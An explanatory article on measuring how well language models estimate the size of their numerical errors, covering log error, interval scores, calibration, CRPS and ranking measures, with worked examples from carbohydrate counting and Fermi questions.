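# Do language models know how large their numerical errors are?

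## The chance of being wrong and the size of the error

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and then answers questions by producing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People often ask them for numbers, such as the carbohydrate in a lunch, the price of a dishwasher or the count of ants on Earth. Some of the answers are off by a few per cent and some by a factor of a thousand, and they look alike on the screen. Researchers in *uncertainty estimation* study signals that show how far to trust a model's output, and that might distinguish the small errors from the large ones. The signal might be a confidence score that the model writes next to its answer, a lower and upper bound, the probabilities it computes for each word, or how much its answers vary when someone asks again.

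Most research on language models' confidence has dealt with answers that are simply right or wrong. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Critic to Confidence* that confidence in numerical predictions has had far less attention. Suppose a model gives the population of a town, with a 40% chance that the figure comes from an old census and is off by up to 5%. It also gives the daily dose of a vitamin, with a 40% chance that it has written milligrams for micrograms and is off by a factor of a thousand. The correct confidence in each answer is 60%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would report the same number for both. A reader couldn't tell from that number that the population figure is good enough for planning a bus route even if it is wrong, while a wrong dose could put somebody in hospital.

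*I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, an experiment by the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, found a milder case of this. It sent 13 photographs of food to four models, each more than 500 times per model, and asked for a carbohydrate estimate and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a confidence of about 0.80 for both a bakery cookie and a cheese sandwich, though its estimates were off by an average of 1.9 grams for the cookie and 12 grams for the sandwich.

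### Three ways to measure an error

*Absolute error* is the difference between the answer and the truth, in the units of the question. It suits cases where the harm depends on the amount. People with type 1 diabetes match their insulin to the carbohydrate they eat. At a ratio of one unit per 10 grams, an estimate that is 10 grams too high means one unit too many, whether the meal held 20 grams or 90. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) compared the four models with clinicians on 124 written meal descriptions. For this reason, it reported errors in grams and converted them into insulin doses.

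*Relative error* is the difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the true value. It works well for prices and budgets, but rather badly for meals. If a model estimates 3 grams of carbohydrate for an omelette that contains 1 gram, the relative error is 200%, but the insulin dose changes by only a fifth of a unit. Relative error is also lopsided, because for a positive quantity an answer that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, while an answer that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2021) shows that choosing a prediction method by its average percentage error systematically favours methods whose predictions are too low.

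Neither measure is much use for quantities that might lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Published estimates of the number of ants on Earth, for example, range from 10^15, which first appeared in a children's book with no calculation, to 10^17 (Fayle and Klimes, 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*). The best estimate is now 2 × 10^16, or 20 quadrillion. If that is the true number, the children's book has a relative error of 95%, while an answer of one million ants, or one for every 8,000 people, has a relative error of 100%. Relative error therefore separates a respectable early guess from an absurd one by only five percentage points.

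*Log error* separates them. It is the absolute base-10 logarithm of the ratio of answer to truth:

log error = |log₁₀(answer / truth)|

A log error of 1 means that the answer is too high or too low by a factor of ten (an *order of magnitude*), and 3 means a factor of a thousand. Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and true values to correct the bias in percentage error. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of model performance based on the log accuracy ratio*, use it in space science to weight errors more equally across several orders of magnitude.

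| Answer | Truth | Absolute error | Relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 g of carbohydrate | 40 g | 12 g | 30% | 0.15 |
| 10^15 ants | 2 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 95% | 1.3 |
| 10^17 ants | 2 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^16 | 400% | 0.7 |
| 1 million ants | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 | 100% | 10.3 |

Log error can make an important error look small. In the first row, the 12-gram error is worth more than a unit of insulin at the ratio above, but its log error is only 0.15. Log error is also undefined when the true value is zero, and Zagaroli and colleagues deliberately included meals with almost no carbohydrate. But it works very well for the town and the vitamin. A 5% error in the population is a log error of about 0.02, and a thousandfold error in the dose is a log error of 3. If each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong by that much, the average log error is below 0.01 for the population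 and 1.2 for the dose.

All three measures depend on a reference value, which may itself be wrong. Fayle and Klimes expect the ant count to rise as more data come in, so a log error of 0.2 on that question could reflect a mistake in the model's answer or in the reference.

### What a cut-off throws away

Researchers often set a tolerance to classify numerical errors as right or wrong. Zagaroli and colleagues counted the meals on which each model came within 5, 10 and 15 grams of the clinicians. Claude 4 Sonnet came within 10 grams on 88.7% of them. It was off by more than 10 grams on the other 14, and by more than 15 grams on 11 of those. Because 15 grams is the largest tolerance, the counts would not distinguish an error of 16 grams from one of 160. Yet at the 10-gram tolerance, an error of 9.9 grams counts as a success and one of 10.1 as a failure.

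Cut-offs are sensible when some errors are harmless, but confidence scores based on them don't show how large an error is likely to be. If "correct" means "within 7.5 grams", then 60% confidence means a 60% chance that the estimate is within 7.5 grams and a 40% chance that it is off by any larger amount. Dhaliwal and colleagues make this point about training. They compare a reward that depends only on whether an estimate fell inside a tolerance (7.5 grams for carbohydrate, 5 dollars for product prices) with rewards that shrink as the error grows, and observe that the first discards "error magnitude information". Their alternative treats confidence as a prediction of the error itself.

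### Intervals and the words for judging them

The usual way to find out how large a person or a model thinks their error might be is to ask for an *interval*, a lower and an upper bound that contain the true value with a stated probability. "The Nile is between 6,000 and 7,000 km long, with 90% probability" is an interval. Scientists have long given rough versions. Fayle and Klimes recount that the entomologist who estimated in 1960 that the world had 10^18 insects thought the figure was probably correct only to within two orders of magnitude. That gives bounds of 10^16 and 10^20, but no exact probability.

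*Coverage* is the share of questions whose true value lies inside the model's interval. If a model gives intervals for the lengths of 20 rivers and 13 of the intervals contain the true length, coverage is 65%.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. For confidence scores, this means that about 60% of the answers marked "60%" are right. For intervals, it means that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, matches the stated probability. At the 90% level, that is 18 intervals out of 20. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which tests models on rough-estimate questions, states that a 95% interval should achieve close to 95% coverage.

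*Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are. "Between 6,000 and 7,000 km" is sharper than "between 1 and 100,000 km", whatever the true distance is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and what actually happened. It recommends the sharpest forecasts *subject to* calibration. Without that condition, the narrowest intervals would rank best, however often they missed.

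*Overprecision* means giving intervals that are too narrow for the stated confidence. The 13 hits out of 20 would be overprecision if the model had called its intervals 90%. The term comes from psychology, where *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses it to distinguish excessive certainty from two other things called overconfidence: overrating one's own score and overrating one's rank among others. People are badly overprecise. In the studies the paper cites, their 90% intervals contained the answer less than half the time.

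Moore and Healy also explain why right-or-wrong questions are poorly suited to measuring this. Suppose people are asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they are. Anyone who is too sure of their answer has also overrated their own performance, and no analysis can separate the two errors. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They ask for a lower and an upper bound on a numerical answer and set the confidence level in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce a percentage.

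### Four questions in place of one

"Do language models know how large their numerical errors are?" runs together several things that a model could get right or wrong independently.

1. **Are the intervals wide enough on average?** This compares coverage with the stated probability over a whole set of questions.
2. **Do they widen when more confidence is asked for?** A 99% interval for the length of the Nile has to be wider than a 50% interval for the same river. That sounds too easy to be worth testing, but Bahaj and colleagues found no correlation between the level they asked for and the length they got.
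3. **Are they wider on the questions where the error is larger?** Here the comparison is between questions at one fixed level of confidence. The town should get a narrow interval and the vitamin a wide one.
4. **Does anything flag gross slips?** A *slip* is a discrete mistake such as a wrong unit or a dropped zero. A model that has written milligrams for micrograms may well put a tidy interval around the wrong number, so the warning might have to come from somewhere else, such as a check of the units.

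A model's intervals can be the right width on average without showing which answers have the largest errors. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, getting 90 of them to within 20% and missing the other ten by a factor of a thousand. If it gives every answer a 90% interval running from half the answer to double the answer, exactly 90 of the intervals contain the true value. The intervals are then perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for finding the ten large errors because they all have the same relative width.

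Gneiting and colleagues have a cleaner version, which they call the climatological forecaster. In each round of their simulation, a number μ, which stands for the day's weather situation, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster uses μ. The climatological forecaster ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard graphical check of calibration gave essentially the same result for both.

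The climatological forecaster's 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time on days when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time on days when μ is 2, because the central estimate of 0 is much further off on those days and the interval is no wider. Coverage averaged over all days is still 90%, so the check does not detect this difference.

A model could also have the opposite problem, with intervals that are all ten times too narrow but still ordered correctly, widest where the errors are largest. That model would fail on average coverage, but multiplying every width by the same factor would largely fix it. The model with identical intervals can't be fixed this way. Covering its ten large errors would require stretching all 100 intervals to a factor of a thousand each way, which would make the 90 good answers look worthless.

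### The spread of the answers and the distance to the truth

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different numbers on different tries. One simple way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the question many times and see how widely the answers scatter. But the scatter depends only on the model, so the answers can be close together and still far from the true value.

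The cheese sandwich shows how far apart they can be. By the packet label it held 40 grams of carbohydrate. Diabettech put the photograph to Claude 510 times and got about 28 grams every time, with a variation of 0.3%, or less than a tenth of a gram. Every one of the 510 answers was 12 grams too low. For repeated answers to one question, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance of the answers

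For the sandwich the first part is 144 and the second is below 0.01. Asking again and averaging can only reduce the second.

The argument for the wisdom of crowds requires that members of the crowd make independent mistakes. Repeated answers from one model share its parameters and training data, so they also share its systematic mistakes (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026, *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*). Close agreement among them shows only that the model's belief is stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case a *self-consistent error*, in which 15 random samples all mean the same thing as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. Detectors that rely on disagreement cannot detect these errors.

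Some studies measure only the scatter in a model's estimates. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, sent each of 40 meal photographs to two models 60 times. They separated the variation caused by changes in camera angle or dish arrangement from the variation between repeated estimates of the same photograph. They did not compare the estimates with true values, and they limit their conclusions to precision.

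A wide spread in repeated answers still shows that some of them are far off, even when the true value is unknown. For a photograph of paella, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 55 to 484 grams, which cannot all be close to the truth. In the formula above, the average squared error is at least as large as the variance but can be larger, so answers that agree can still be wrong. Diabettech's advice to ask three to five times and look at the spread would therefore have caught the problem with the paella but missed the error on the sandwich. Asking a different model may not reveal the error either, since both Gemini models in the experiment also settled on roughly 28 grams for the sandwich.

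## How numerical errors and intervals are scored

### Scores for single answers

The simplest summary of a set of numerical answers is their *mean log error*. Suppose a model answers six questions with log errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. The mean is 4.9 / 6 = 0.82, or a factor of about 6.6. This describes none of the six answers very well, because the one answer that is off by a factor of a thousand contributes 3 of the 4.9. The median log error is only 0.35, or a factor of 2.2.

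A score with a floor limits the influence of such answers. Science competitions for school students often include *Fermi questions*, which ask for an estimate built from rough facts and a chain of arithmetic, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket. Judges give full marks for the right order of magnitude and take off a third for each order by which the answer misses. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, turned this rule into a continuous score:

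score = max(0, 1 − log error / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, an answer off by a factor of two scores 0.90, and an answer off by a factor of ten scores 0.67. Anything off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0. The mean score for the six answers above is 0.73.

The score depends only on the final number, so a lucky answer does as well as a well-reasoned one. A model that Kalyan and colleagues trained multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" to estimate that 100,000 people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The estimate scored 0.98 because the reference answer was 85,090.

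The floor also hides how far off the worst answers are. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every question scores 0.22 on average. That score means the average error is 2.3 orders of magnitude when every error above 3 is counted as 3, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the answer is typically two to three orders off. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the true answers in the same test set range from 10^−29 to 10^90. An answer of 1,000 has a log error of 87 when the true answer is 10^90.

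### The interval score

Unlike these two measures, coverage takes into account the model's own view of its error. But a model could reach 90% coverage without knowing anything, by giving nine intervals from zero to infinity and a narrow one that misses the true value. The *interval score*, or Winkler score, discourages this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. Lower is better, although some papers reverse the sign so that higher is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out.

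For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, researchers apply the score to logarithms. Let l, u and y be the base-10 logarithms of the lower bound, the upper bound and the truth, and let α be the stated chance of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest bound, if y is outside)

Suppose the true value is 10^6 and the model's 90% interval runs from 10^4 to 10^5. On a log10 scale, the interval's width is 1 and the true value lies 1 above the upper bound, so the score is 1 + 20 × 1 = 21. An interval from 10^3 to 10^7 contains the true value and scores 4, its width. If the model had given the first interval as a 99% interval instead, α would be 0.01 and the same miss would score 1 + 200 × 1 = 201.

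Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) take logarithms before scoring in *QuantSightBench*, a set of 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. When they asked GPT-5.1 for the population of the Montreal area in 2027, it gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which is 440,000 wide. An interval of 200 to 300 deaths for a plane crash is only 100 wide and would hardly affect an average that included Montreal. On the log scale, the widths are 0.04 and 0.18, so the Montreal interval is correctly treated as the narrower of the two.

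The interval score's weakness is that it combines two faults, being too wide and missing the truth, in one number. A 90% interval scores 4 if it spans four orders of magnitude and contains the truth, but also if it spans one order of magnitude and misses the truth by 0.15 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.4. Readers also need the coverage and the average width to know which fault a model has.

### Why an honest interval has the best expected score

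A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report their actual beliefs. The interval score is proper, and the proof is short. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the log answer being x or less. Now raise the lower bound l by a tiny amount δ. The interval becomes narrower, which saves δ. But if the truth lies below l, the miss grows by δ and costs an extra (2/α) × δ. The forecaster thinks this has probability F(l), so the expected change in the score is:

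δ × [(2/α) × F(l) − 1]

This is negative as long as F(l) is below α/2, so raising the lower bound helps until F(l) reaches α/2 and hurts after that. The best lower bound is therefore the point where F(l) = α/2. By the same argument, the best upper bound leaves a probability of α/2 above it. For a 90% interval, this means a 5% chance that the truth is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above.

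For example, a forecaster might think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below 10^3 and a 15% chance that it is below 10^4. Moving the lower bound of a 90% interval from 10^3 to 10^4 would reduce the width by 1 but add between 20 × 0.05 = 1 and 20 × 0.15 = 3 in expected penalties, so the forecaster would expect to score worse by pretending to be more certain.

*LLMs are Overconfident* proves the result for FermiEval, its benchmark of Fermi questions, in an appendix. The result holds on a logarithmic scale as well as for the original numbers, because taking logarithms doesn't change which values lie below a bound.

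FermiEval's prompt asks the language model for a 90% interval without mentioning the score, so the model has no particular reason to minimise it. The proof shows only that the scoring doesn't put an honest model at a disadvantage. Even an honest model could still lose points by leaving a 10% chance below its interval and none above, since this is a valid 90% interval but not the one with the best expected score.

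### From two bounds to a whole distribution

An interval shows only two points of what a model believes. The *pinball loss* scores one such point at a time. A *quantile* at level τ is a value that the truth has probability τ of falling below, so the upper bound of a central 90% interval is the 95% quantile. If a model gives q as its quantile and the truth is y, the loss is:

- τ × (y − q) if the truth is above q
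- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the truth is below q

Suppose a model puts its 95% quantile at 10^5. If the truth is 10^6, the pinball loss on the log10 scale is 0.95. If the truth is 10^4, which is equally far away, the loss is only 0.05, because the truth should fall below a 95% quantile 95% of the time. At the 50% level, equal errors in either direction give the same loss, and the median has the lowest expected loss. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) adds that pinball loss grows in proportion to the error, so outliers affect it less than they affect squared error.

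The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. In the earlier miss, the lower bound of 10^4 was a 5% quantile, so its loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The upper bound has a loss of 0.95. The losses add up to 1.05, and multiplying by 2/α = 20 gives a score of 21. One quantile alone is weak evidence, since a model could place its 95% quantile well and still have a very inaccurate median.

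The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the probability the model gives to an answer of z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 0 when z is below the true value y and 1 otherwise. The score therefore measures how far the model's distribution is from one that puts all its probability on the true value. When a model gives only a list of quantiles, twice their average pinball loss approximates the score well, as in *SPECTRA* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting.

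Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 10^4, 10^5 and 10^6, and the true value is 10^6. The cumulative probability F is 1/3 between 4 and 5 on the log scale and 2/3 between 5 and 6, so the CRPS is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56. A model that answered only 10^5 would have a CRPS of 1, which is its log error. If the true value were 10^5, the first model would score 0.22 and the second would score 0. Lower scores are better, so in this example spreading the probability helps more when the central answer is wrong (by 0.44) than it hurts when that answer is right (by 0.22).

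CRPS is proper too. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compares it with squared error. Squared error is lowest on average when a model always reports the mean of its distribution, so it does not reward a realistic spread. With CRPS, reporting the full distribution gives a lower expected score than reporting any single number, unless the answer is certain.

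CRPS has the same units as the quantity being estimated, so an average over salaries and body weights would mean very little. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas ask language models for full probability distributions over quantities such as average salaries. They divide the model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five real data points. A ratio below 1 means the model scored better than that estimate.

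A low CRPS doesn't show that a model knows how large its errors are. A model that gives single numbers with no spread, and is always off by a log error of 0.1, scores 0.1 every time. This is better than the 0.22 that the three-value forecast scores when its middle value is exactly right, even though the single-number model is wrong every time and its answers allow for no error.

### Measures of ranking

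To find out whether wide intervals go with large errors, researchers use measures that look only at the order of the questions. The *width–error correlation* ranks the questions by the width of the model's interval and again by the size of its error, and then correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is:

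correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If the model ranks five questions correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Even a perfect model of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because an answer with high uncertainty is sometimes nearly right by luck. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew random errors from normal distributions with known spreads. The correlation between spread and error was only about 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when the largest spread was three times the smallest, a range they consider realistic for chemical data.

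This makes a correlation of 0.4, for example, hard to interpret. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that its uncertainties were useful, and another that took 0.52 as a reason for caution. They suggest simulating errors from the model's stated uncertainties to calculate what the correlation would be if those uncertainties were accurate. For nine models that predict a chemical property, the actual correlations were 0.10 to 0.14, while the simulated ones were 0.18 to 0.21. The correlations would have been low even with accurate uncertainties, but the models' poor uncertainties lowered them further.

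How width is measured also matters. Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true value, and take the middle of the interval as the model's estimate. This removes differences of scale, but it also makes the measured width depend on the true value, which the model wasn't given. For example, an interval from 10 to 1,000 has a midpoint of 505. If the true value is 500, the relative width is about 2 and the relative error is 0.01. If the true value is 50, the relative width is about 20 and the relative error is 9.1. Comparing the two cases would suggest that the model widens its interval when it is wrong, although the interval is the same in both. Measuring width on the log scale avoids this problem.

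The *area under the sparsification error curve* (AUSE) is closer to how people would use an uncertainty estimate. It comes from computer vision, where *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced it to judge predictions of how each pixel in a video moves. Dhaliwal and colleagues use it for language models' estimates of carbohydrate and prices. The calculation works as follows:

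1. Drop the answer that the model trusts least, such as the one with the widest interval, and calculate the average error of the rest. Repeat until one answer is left.
2. Do the same again, but drop the answer with the largest actual error each time. This is the best possible order, which researchers call the *oracle*.
3. Average the difference between the two results over all the steps.

In the notation of *Structured SIR* (2026), if c_model(i) and c_oracle(i) are the average errors of the i answers that remain, then:

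AUSE = (1/N) × Σ [c_model(i) − c_oracle(i)]

An AUSE of 0 means that the model's order is as good as the oracle's.

### Six questions and two models

In this example, two models give the same six answers, so both have the log errors from the start of this section: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. The models give different 90% intervals. Each interval extends equally far above and below the answer on the log scale.

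Model A always uses a half-width of 1, so every interval runs from a tenth of the model's answer to ten times that answer. Model B uses half-widths of 0.15, 0.15, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2. Both models' intervals cover the first five questions, though A's only just covers the fifth, and both miss the last.

Model A's six widths add up to 12. Its miss is 2 beyond the bound, which adds 20 × 2 = 40, so its average score is 52 / 6 = 8.7. Model B's widths add up to 8.8 and its miss adds 20 × 1 = 20, so its average score is 28.8 / 6 = 4.8. Model B does better because its intervals are narrower on the easy questions and wider on the hard one.

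For the AUSE, dropping B's answer with the widest interval removes the error of 3 and lowers the average error from 0.82 to 0.38. Dropping the next three in order of width lowers it to 0.23, 0.13 and 0.10. The oracle would drop the same answers, so B's AUSE is 0. Model A's intervals give no order for dropping answers. If its answers are dropped at random, the expected average error stays at 0.82. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) uses this flat line as its baseline. The average gap between that line and the oracle is 0.52.

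The last column of the table shows what happens if B's intervals shrink to a tenth of their width.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B, widths divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average width | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Interval score at 90% | 8.7 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Width–error correlation | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| AUSE | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish A from B, and the two ranking measures don't distinguish B from its useless shrunken version. The interval score differs for all three, but doesn't show why. The correlation for A is undefined because all its intervals have the same width, and *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) warns that ranking measures don't apply to such cases.

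AUSE also depends on how large the errors are. If every log error doubled, A's AUSE would double too, although its ranking would be no worse. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* therefore uses a normalised version to compare rankings across different conditions. AUSE changes with the type of average as well. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on forecasts of river flow, gives root mean square error as an example of an average. Using it for the six questions would raise the starting error from 0.82 to 1.31 and give the one huge error even more weight.

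Model B's order is perfect only to keep the example simple. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, argues that the oracle is the wrong standard for uncertainties that describe a range of possible errors. A model could match it only if its errors always increased with its stated uncertainties, with no role for chance. He instead simulates errors from the stated uncertainties, much as Rasmussen and colleagues do, and checks whether the model's curve is close to the simulated one. Unlike the oracle, this comparison can detect uncertainties that are in the right order but the wrong size. In one materials dataset, the curve lay below the simulated one because the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about 1.4. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) extends the warning about the oracle to uncertainties given as intervals.

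Another way to check both order and size is to sort the questions into groups by stated uncertainty and compare the typical error in each group with the error that the uncertainty implies. Rasmussen and colleagues prefer this to a single overall score, because opposite mistakes can cancel in an average. When they made the errors 25% too large for the smaller uncertainties and 20% too small for the larger ones, the overall calibration check still came out almost perfect. However, grouping needs many questions, and the result can depend on the number of groups. In another dataset, Pernot found a cluster of suspiciously tiny errors with 30 groups but not with 20.

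### Traps

**Zero and negative values have no logarithm.** According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, only 529 of the 557 test questions from Kalyan and colleagues have a positive, finite answer, so the rest can't have a log error. "Between 0 and 10 deaths" is a sensible forecast, but the interval's width on the log scale is infinite. Adding a small constant to every number before taking logarithms avoids the problem with zeros, but the result then depends on the constant. If the truth is 0 and the model answers 9, adding 1 to both gives a log error of 1, while adding 0.01 gives almost 3. Absolute error is a better choice for these questions, and for quantities that can be negative, such as profits and temperatures.

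**Natural and base-10 logarithms give different scores.** The natural logarithm of a number is 2.303 times its base-10 logarithm, so the score of 21 for the earlier miss becomes 48.4 with natural logarithms. The choice of base doesn't affect which model ranks first, but it matters when comparing scores across papers. FermiEval counts base-10 exponents, while the formula in QuantSightBench has "log" without a base. If that means the natural logarithm, a QuantSightBench score of 7 would be equivalent to about 3 in base 10.

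Logarithms can also confuse the model being tested. When a model in OpenEstimate chooses a lognormal distribution, it has to give the natural logarithm of the median. Renda and colleagues warn in their prompt that entering 30 for a median of 30 dollars would mean 10 trillion dollars. The resulting log error of 11.6 would reflect a misunderstanding of the answer format rather than the model's knowledge of the quantity.

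**Whole exponents can hide or exaggerate errors.** FermiEval's reference answers and interval bounds are all whole powers of ten. If each reference answer is rounded to the nearest power, 10^5 stands for everything from about 32,000 to 316,000. A model that answers 10^5 then has a recorded error of zero even when the true value is three times as large. Near the edge of the range, a 10% difference can become a whole order of magnitude, because 30,000 rounds to 10^4 and 33,000 rounds to 10^5.

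*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* instead interprets the labels on Science Olympiad questions as the power of ten left after removing the leading digits, so 80,000 has the label 10^4. A model that answered exactly 80,000 would then appear to have a log error of 0.9.

Using whole exponents also affects coverage. If a model assigns a 60% probability to 10^5 and 20% each to 10^4 and 10^6, its 90% interval has to run from 10^4 to 10^6, which contains 100% of the probability. *LLMs are Overconfident* proves that the best interval holds *at least* the stated probability, and exactly that probability when the distribution is continuous. A model that has accurate probabilities and reports its best interval should therefore cover somewhat more than 90% of the answers on this benchmark, so coverage below 90% is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

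**At 99%, a few far misses make up most of the score.** In the six-question example, raising the stated level to 99% without changing the intervals increases A's average score from 8.7 to 68.7 and B's from 4.8 to 34.8. B's one miss accounts for 200 of its total of 208.8. If B had used a half-width of 3 instead of 2 for that question, its average would have been 1.8.

Because of the same effect, scores at different confidence levels cannot be compared directly. In FermiEval, GPT-4o mini's average score was 27.92 at 90% confidence and 237.57 at 99%, although its intervals contained the truth about equally often. Most of the increase comes from the multiplier, which rises from 20 to 200. At 99%, a perfectly calibrated model would miss about five of the benchmark's 500 test questions, and its average score would depend heavily on how far those five answers fell outside its intervals.

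## Fermi questions and how errors build up in an estimate

How wide an interval should be depends on what went into the estimate. Nobody has counted the fish in the sea, so anyone estimating their number has to multiply and divide quantities they can guess, and each guess has its own error.

### How many fish are in the oceans?

Abrams, in *Fermi Questions*, a guide to the Science Olympiad event of that name, works out the number of fish like this:

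1. The Earth is a sphere about 12,800 km across, so its surface is about 5 × 10^8 km². Oceans cover 70% of that, or 3.5 × 10^8 km².
2. Most fish live in the top 10 metres. This layer has a volume of 3.5 × 10^15 m³.
3. Each fish has about 1,000 m³ to itself. Dividing the volume by this gives 3.5 × 10^12 fish.

The narrator of *Finding Nemo* puts the number of fish at 3.7 trillion. Abrams calls the close match between the estimate and this figure "somewhat accidental", because the estimate assumes both the depth and the space per fish. If most fish lived in the top 100 metres, the same calculation would give ten times as many.

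### How errors in the factors combine

On the log scale, multiplication becomes addition and division becomes subtraction, and the same goes for the errors. For an answer of the form a × b / c:

error of answer = error of a + error of b − error of c

Each error here is log₁₀(guess / truth) and keeps its sign, so −1 means ten times too low.

Kalyan and colleagues asked a model they had trained how many jelly beans fill a bucket. The model used the right method, dividing the volume of a bucket by the volume of a bean, but it used 0.005 cubic feet for the bucket instead of 0.67 (an error of −2.13) and 0.0005 for the bean instead of 0.00012 (an error of +0.62). The error of the answer is therefore −2.13 − 0.62 = −2.75. The model answered 10, while the reference answer is 5,583. If it had made both volumes too small by the same factor, the errors would have cancelled.

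Usually nobody knows the errors themselves, only their likely size. Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2. On the log scale this is a standard deviation of 0.3, so each guess is within a factor of 2 of the truth about two times in three. If the errors are independent, some push the answer up and others push it down, and the total spread is √5 × 0.3 = 0.67, a factor of about 4.7. If all five err together, the spread is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, a factor of about 32. For n factors with spread s, and a correlation of r between any two errors, the general formula is:

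total spread = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

| Correlation between errors | Total spread | As a factor | 90% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.7 | factor of 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 15 | factor of 80 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 32 | factor of 300 |

The last column assumes that the log errors follow a normal distribution. A model that treated its errors as independent would give the interval in the first row. If the errors were perfectly correlated, that interval would contain the truth only 54% of the time. So a model could judge its uncertainty about each factor correctly and still give far too narrow an interval for the product. Errors could be correlated because several factors came from the same bad source, or because the model tends to guess low on anything large.

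A very uncertain factor can also contribute much more error than the others. If the depth and the space per fish are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the fish estimate has a spread of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 26. A better figure for the area of the oceans would not reduce that spread.

### Ignorance and slips

The errors discussed so far come from ignorance, which spreads answers smoothly around the truth, with small errors more common than large ones. A slip instead multiplies or divides the answer by a fixed factor, such as 10 or 1,000.

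Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), part of a project to build a new Fermi benchmark, includes an example close to the border between the two. The question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The reference solution divides about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement by the roughly 350 kg in a cubic metre of concrete, then divides by the canyon's volume to get about 0.28%.

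The model got the canyon's volume right to within about 10%. But it put the production of *concrete* at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes, which looks very much like the figure for cement. Concrete weighs about seven times as much as the cement in it, and the model's answer was about six times too low. The ranges it gave for its factors allowed for uncertainty about the tonnage but not for the possibility of using the wrong material's figure. They imply a standard deviation of only 0.17 on the log10 scale, while the error was 0.77, or 4.5 standard deviations.

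Whether an interval should allow for slips depends on the confidence level. Suppose that 100 estimates have the spread of 0.67 from before, and that three of them also contain a slip by a factor of 1,000. The 90% intervals can miss all three as long as they contain the true value for 90 of the other 97. This only requires widening the intervals from a factor of 13 each way to a factor of 16.

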